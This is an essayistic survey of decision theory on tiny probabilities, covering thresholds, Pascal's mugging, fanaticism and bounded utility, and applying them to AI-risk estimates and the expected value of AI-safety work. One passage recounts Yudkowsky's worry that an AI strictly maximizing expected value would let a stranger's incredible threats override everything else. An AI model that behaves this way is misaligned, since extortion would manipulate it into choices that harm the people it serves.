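Smith developed the threshold idea to deal with the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised in 2004. The player wins $2^n/n if heads first comes up on an odd toss, and loses that amount if it first comes up on an even one. The outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4 dollars and so on to the expected value. In that order the sum approaches 69 cents, but rearranging the terms can produce any total, and the rules don't specify an order. A threshold leaves a finite list of terms, which has the same sum in any order. If probabilities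 of 1/128 and below are ignored and the rest are scaled up, the game is worth about 63 cents. If the 1/128 outcome is included, it is worth 77 cents.

Buchak also needs a threshold. She squares the probability of winning at least a given amount, which makes the St. Petersburg game worth $3, but the weighted sum is infinite again if the prizes are $4^n.

The comparison with tolerances is less convincing for the St. Petersburg game, because whether a small error in a probability is harmless depends on the prize attached to it. A carpenter can ignore a tenth of a millimetre because the shelf will still fit. In this game, each ignored outcome adds as much to the expected value as the first toss does, and together the ignored outcomes add more than all the outcomes the person still counts.

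The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Smith's principle permits people to ignore small chances but does not oblige them to. Someone who sets the threshold just below 1/2^1,000 and pays $1,000 for the game has therefore done nothing wrong by Smith's standard. Showing that this person is irrational would require a duty to ignore small chances. Finite precision is a poor basis for such a duty here, because anyone can calculate the probabilities of a fair coin exactly.

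Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends a duty to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities involved. His examples are the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes an incredible promise of a vast reward. He argues that people who maximize expected utility in such cases will "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door".

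Monton lets each person choose the threshold. His own is roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row, about one in a quadrillion, which makes the St. Petersburg game worth about $50. That is more than ten times what people usually bid.

His threshold prevents people from giving up a fortune for one turn, but his reason for it applies much more widely. Someone who stakes everything on a 1-in-100 chance of an enormous prize will also very probably end up poor, and a threshold of one in a quadrillion does not stop them. If near-certain poverty is what makes the gamble foolish, Allais's rule of first deciding how much one can afford to lose addresses the problem more directly.

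Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for neglecting very small probabilities, which is that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish them from zero. This is plausible for many predictions about the world, but it doesn't justify neglecting them when the player knows the coin is fair.

### Which outcomes fall below the threshold

Gorovitz's threshold removes each outcome from the seventh toss on, but together these outcomes have a probability of 1/64, which is above the threshold. A person who treats "a prize of at least $128" as a single possibility therefore cannot ignore it, and the expected value is infinite again.

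The same run of tails also creates a problem during play. Before the first toss, the player would have sold all winnings beyond toss six for a cent. After six tails, the rest of the game is a new St. Petersburg game with every prize multiplied by 64, so by the same method it is worth 64 × $6, or $384.

The Granada games raise a related problem. In the table, ignoring chances of 1/128 and below makes the €128 game worth €1 less than the €64 game, even though it never pays less. The €128 game replaces a 1/64 chance of €64 with a 1/128 chance of €64 and a 1/128 chance of €128, and both are small enough to ignore.

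The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example. A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so the probability of each order is below even Borel's cosmic limit, yet every shuffle produces one of them. Smith can reply that the threshold varies. Someone facing half a million separate one-in-a-million chances can use a threshold below one in a million, and the threshold for the deck can be lower still. This avoids the absurdity, but the threshold is supposed to determine which small chances matter, and people must then know that before they can choose it.

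It seems simpler to treat orders of the deck that are equally good for the person as one outcome. If a bet depends only on whether the top card is red, there are two outcomes, each with a probability of 1/2. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game where this doesn't help. A random draw picks a whole number from −1 up to some very large N, and the player receives that many dollars. No two results are equally good, and each has a probability below the threshold. The game is clearly worth playing, since the most the player can lose is a dollar, but a person who ignores every improbable outcome has no outcomes left to evaluate. Pruss concludes that the rule needs amending rather than abandoning.

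One possible amendment applies the threshold to the chance of winning at least a certain amount. Suppose the numbers run from −1 to 998 and the threshold is 1/100. The chance of winning $989 or more is exactly 1/100, so the ten largest prizes count as $988 each. This lowers the game's value of $498.50 by about five cents. With a threshold of 1/128, the method values the St. Petersburg game at $8 instead of $6. If one game pays at least as much as another in every outcome, the method never values it lower, so the problem with the Granada games disappears.

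But Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that separating the harmless cases from the others cannot save the threshold, because every way of doing so will either yield verdicts as extreme as those of ordinary expected utility theory or make preferences circular.

The amended rule above has the first kind of problem, because it keeps the sudden jump in value that troubled d'Alembert. Under this rule, a 1/128 chance of $1 billion counts for nothing, yet a person who has that chance should be willing to pay millions to raise it by one in a trillion.

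A circle can arise if a person compares options two at a time and ignores any combination of results with a probability of 1/128 or less. Take three options:

- A pays $6,400 if the first six tosses are all tails, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $50 for certain.
- C pays $6,400 if the first seven tosses are all tails, and otherwise $20.

The person prefers A to B, because six tails has a probability of 1/64 and makes A worth $100. They prefer B to C, because they ignore seven tails, which leaves C worth $20. But they also prefer C to A. Seven tails has a probability of 1/128, and so does six tails followed by heads, so they ignore both. C then pays $20 and A pays nothing. Someone with these preferences would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option they started with.

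### Large risks for small rewards

Ignoring a possibility to get a sensible price for one gamble also affects every other decision that depends on that possibility. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who sets the probability of something to zero will refuse any bet on it. With a threshold of 1/128, that person would also sell for one cent a ticket that pays $1 million if seven tosses all come up tails, accepting a 1 in 128 chance of ruin.

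Hájek criticized Smith's principle in 2014, and Yoaav Isaacs did so in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaacs showed that the principle, together with a consistency condition that Smith also accepts, sometimes leads a person to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

Suppose that pressing a button pays $1 and carries a 1/128 chance of death. If that chance counts as zero, every press earns $1 at no risk. But someone who sets out to press the button 500 times has about a 2 percent chance of living to collect the $500.

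Smith and Monton reply that people should evaluate similar choices together. As a single decision, pressing the button 500 times carries a 98 percent chance of death, which is above any sensible threshold. This is a good answer if the person knows 500 offers are coming, but less so if the offers arrive one at a time without warning. It also seems to give the wrong reason for refusing, because a 1/128 chance of death is a bad trade for a dollar even if the offer comes only once.

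A lower threshold makes the problem less urgent. At Monton's threshold of one in a quadrillion, someone pressing such a button every second would need about 25 million years to reach an even chance of dying. But that threshold does not explain why people refuse to pay $25 for the St. Petersburg game.

Smith could use a threshold of 1/128 for coin games and a much lower one when lives are at stake. But if the threshold should fall as the possible losses grow, it should arguably also fall as the possible gains grow, and the prizes in the St. Petersburg game grow without limit.

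## Tiny chances of enormous outcomes and priorities about AI, 2007 to 2026

Later writers, not Gorovitz, brought the St. Petersburg puzzle into discussions of AI. They asked whether a person should give up something certain for a tiny chance of something enormous, and the St. Petersburg game is only one case of that question.

The question also arises when the expected value is finite, as in d'Alembert's game of 100 tosses. A game that stops after 10,000 tosses has an expected value of $10,000, but a player who paid that much to play would lose money 8,191 times in 8,192.

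### Pascal's mugging

In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

Yudkowsky was worried about how to design an AI. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis a higher probability if a shorter computer program can describe it. A short program can describe a gigantic number, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. A person would laugh at the stranger, but an AI that strictly followed the calculation would let such threats override everything else, including the fate of the Earth. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory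 solution and asked philosophers for one.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the more people a stranger claims to control, the less likely the claim is to be true. Yudkowsky later pointed out that people who applied this rule would have to reject any theory that implies they can affect vast numbers of others, even if the evidence for it looked overwhelming.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger first offers to return the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims magical powers, and Pascal estimates a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days,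 which have an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

In the St. Petersburg game each prize has a fixed probability, but the mugger can name his prize after hearing the probability. Pascal's first reaction was therefore sound, and it would have kept protecting him if his belief in the mugger's promises had continued to fall at least as fast as the promises grew. Expected utility theory doesn't require belief to fall that fast.

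A probability threshold protects the mugger's victim less reliably. Monton ignores chances below about one in a quadrillion, so he would keep his wallet, but he would hand it to a mugger he found ten times as convincing. Bounded utility protects the victim if no life can be worth more than 10 quadrillion happy days. The finite-bank resolution doesn't help, because the mugger claims to have no such limits.

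### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Anyone who maximizes expected value without limiting it must accept fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, a chance of a large enough good is better, however small the chance. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that people should accept fanaticism in ethics even if they reject expected value theory.

Wilkinson imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other researches how to run human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Wilkinson admits that funding the research seems wrong to him too, and that a large enough finite number of lives raises the same problem. But he distrusts intuitions about small chances. In one experiment, many people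 considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than a risk-free one. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. Gorovitz's 1/128 is slightly less than 1 percent, so this evidence counts directly against it. The evidence is weaker for one chance in 10^100, since people who are wrong to ignore a 1 percent chance could still be right to ignore one that small.

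Wilkinson also answers Smith, arguing that if Smith's tolerance lets a person ignore a probability because it is close to zero, it should also let them ignore twice that probability, then three times, and eventually every probability. Monton argues that life is too short for such gambles to succeed. Wilkinson replies that the fate of the world depends on countless decisions by many people, and that over enough decisions even fanatical bets succeed. But if the chance of success is one in 10^100, this would take far more decisions than humanity could ever make.

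Wilkinson's argument from ancient Egypt is harder to answer. Suppose the world's value is N/(N + 10), where N is the number of good lives ever lived, so that it approaches 1 but never reaches it. Someone can save 10 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 30. If there have been no other good lives, saving the 10 is better, with an expected value of 0.5 against 0.375 for the gamble. If there have been 1,000 others, the gamble is slightly better, with 0.99024 against 0.99020. The choice therefore depends on how many ancient Egyptians had good lives, although nothing anyone does today can affect them. Wilkinson argues that every way of rejecting fanaticism leads to some version of this problem.

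### A chain of small trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show another drawback of rejecting fanaticism. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by 10 and the chance of getting it by 0.999.

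| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 4,849 | 10^4,849 | 0.7817% |
| 4,850 | 10^4,850 | 0.7809% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks favorable, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are three possible responses: accept fanaticism and take the last ticket, refuse at least one of the trades, or hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. The third makes preferences intransitive, which can lead people to pay for a series of trades that returns them to where they started.

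A person with Gorovitz's threshold of 1/128, or 0.78125 percent, refuses the 4,850th trade. That trade would turn an immensely valuable ticket into a worthless one by lowering its chance of working by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. By then the person has accepted 4,849 trades and has a better than 99 percent chance of dying that night. Monton would accept about 34,640 trades. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no threshold excludes all the objectionable long shots without also excluding acceptable ones.

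Bounded utility leads to more sensible choices here. If x extra years have a utility of x/(x + 100), the person makes five trades and stops with a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years. But it leads to less sensible choices in other cases. Suppose 10^10 years already has nearly the maximum utility. A coin toss that gives 10^10 years for heads and an hour of misery for tails is then better than one that gives 10^80 years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Few people would give up that many years to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

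Fanatics have their own problem with dominance, the principle of preferring what is sure to turn out better. Beckstead and Thomas use fanaticism to build a generalized St. Petersburg game that is better than every prize it can pay, without assuming expected utility theory. In *Infinite Prospects* (2020), Russell and Isaacs describe how this could cost Lin money. She values money by its amount and owns an unplayed St. Petersburg ticket. A seller offers her another unplayed ticket plus $100 for hers, so she spends $50 on a ride to make the trade. When she arrives, she learns that the seller's ticket has won $16. She keeps her own, because an unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. She would have done the same whatever the seller's ticket had won, so she has wasted $50.

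### A ceiling that makes people worse off

Bounded utility faces a further difficulty when the bound applies to the good of many people. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) combines bounded utility with an additive view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's well-being. She shows that together they can favour a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

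A case with two people illustrates the conflict. Under the first policy, a coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 100 units of well-being each or nothing. Under the second, heads gives Ann 100 and Bob nothing, and tails gives Bob 98 and Ann nothing. Ann's expected well-being is 50 under both policies, while Bob's falls from 50 to 49. If the utility of a total T is T/(T + 100), the first policy has an expected utility of about 0.33 and the second about 0.50, so the second is better according to the theory.

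The second policy ranks higher because it ensures that Ann and Bob never lose together. Some people will think this is worth a small sacrifice, particularly when losing together means extinction. But they then care about something besides how well each person can expect to do, and an additive view gives no weight to anything else.

### Whether catastrophe from AI is a tiny chance

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on how improbable a catastrophe is. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misapply the term to anything with high stakes, though it also requires a very small probability.

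Kosonen collects several estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10, counting both human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018, the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In 2021, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill considered 1 in 1,000 within a century a very conservative figure. AI has become far more capable since then, so these estimates show the range of opinion at the time, not current forecasts.

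None of these probabilities is nearly as small as Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion. The first two are above Gorovitz's threshold, and the third is below it. A sceptic who put the risk at one in a million could ignore it under Buffon's or Gorovitz's threshold, but not under Monton's.

### Ten thousand people and one percentage point

Even if the catastrophe is fairly likely, one person's chance of preventing it is tiny. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent. If they contribute equally, each cuts it by one in a million. The table shows the expected number of lives each person saves, depending on what the catastrophe would destroy. The rows about the future use Kosonen's assumption of 11 billion people who each live 80 years.

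| What is at stake | Lives | Expected lives saved per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| A future with a 10% risk of extinction every century | 137.5 billion | 137,500 |
| 87,000 more years | 12 trillion | 12 million |
| A million more years | 140 trillion | 140 million |
| A billion more years | 140,000 trillion | 140 billion |

The finite-bank resolution does little to reduce the expected value here. Limiting the future to a billion years on Earth still leaves 140 billion expected lives per person. In the St. Petersburg game, doubling the bank's wealth adds only a dollar to the expected value, because the player is half as likely to win the extra money. A longer future doesn't make anyone less likely to prevent a catastrophe now, so the expected value grows in proportion to what is at stake.

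Bounding utility can bring the later rows much closer together, though how close depends on the bound. It may barely change the first row. Someone who gave no weight to future people would still have 8,000 lives to consider.

The effect of a threshold depends on what it applies to. With the other 9,999 already at work, one person faces three possible states of the world.

| State | Probability | If this person helps | If this person does not |
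|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe is coming anyway | 9% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| This person is decisive | 0.0001% | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| There is no danger anyway | 90.9999% | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If the person ignores outcomes with a probability of 1/128 or less, the catastrophe still counts, because its probability of 9 percent or 9.0001 percent is well above the threshold. The difference the person makes to that probability also counts. But if the person ignores improbable states instead, the middle row is removed, and helping appears to achieve nothing.

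Kosonen discusses both rules and regards the second as the natural way to argue that individuals should disregard such risks. That rule has a strange result for the group, because all 10,000 people can reason the same way and stay at home, which returns the risk to 10 percent. The expected result is 80 million more deaths among people alive today. Smith and Monton's advice to evaluate similar choices together would avoid this, because the group's chance of being decisive is 1 in 100, but it would also undo the argument for disregarding the risk.

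The rule about states can also favour a worse option. In Kosonen's example, humanity has a billion years left on Earth and must choose between two space programs that cost the same. The first has a 3 percent chance of extending humanity's lifespan to two billion years and a 2 percent chance of extending it to five billion. The second is identical except that it gives only two billion years in half the cases where the first would give five billion, so it never does better and sometimes does worse. With a threshold just above 2 percent, comparing each program with doing nothing removes the five-billion-year cases from both. The second program then looks better, because it has a 4 percent chance of two billion years and the first has only 3 percent.

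### Whether such expected values should set priorities

Greaves and MacAskill are prominent advocates of longtermism, the view that people should be especially concerned with the far future. Kosonen uses their figures to compare two ways of giving away $10,000. Spending it on mosquito nets saves about 2.5 lives. Greaves and MacAskill think that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut a 1-in-1,000 risk by at least a hundredth, so a $10,000 donation would lower the probability by 1 in 10 billion. That is 0.8 expected lives if only people alive today count, so the nets are better. AI safety is better if there are more than 25 billion expected future lives, and Kosonen calculates that this requires humanity to last only 265 years on average. She concludes that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat longtermism.

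The best argument for accepting such reasoning is that people already use it in ordinary decisions. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it hard to state a rule that rejects the usual longtermist projects without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. A single vote rarely decides an election, but people still have good reason to vote when the result matters to millions. Kokotajlo does not extend this defence to every small probability, and calls it naive to put preventing extinction first even at a probability of one in a quadrillion.

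Yudkowsky goes further, although he has long warned about AI. He has said that people concerned with existential risks should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts at all, because some ways of reducing those risks have at least a moderate chance of success.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the size of the numbers. The astronomical figures depend on the present danger being temporary, which he doubts. If the risk stays high in every century, humanity probably doesn't have a long future to save. In the example of the 10,000 people, Thorstad's point removes the last three rows of the table but leaves 137,500 expected lives per person, so it is a strong objection to claims about trillions of lives but only a weak one to working on AI safety.

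Dylan Balfour objects to where the reasoning leads. He imagines a stranger in a pub telling Pascal that a brewery is developing a vaccine against a disease that will end humanity, and that it needs another £2 for its electricity bill. If the story is true, Pascal can save the world by buying the stranger a pint. If any chance of preventing extinction outweighs ordinary concerns, Pascal must spend every waking moment working out which of his actions is least likely to end humanity.

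The pint and the vote differ in the evidence for their small probabilities. Past elections show how often results are close, and crash records show how often seat belts save lives. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. The one in a million in the example comes from dividing an assumed drop of one percentage point by 10,000, and the one in 10 billion comes from a guess about what $1 billion would achieve. If that guess is ten times too high, the donor needs 250 billion future lives instead of 25 billion. If the money has no effect, or speeds up the technology it was meant to make safe, no number of future lives is enough.
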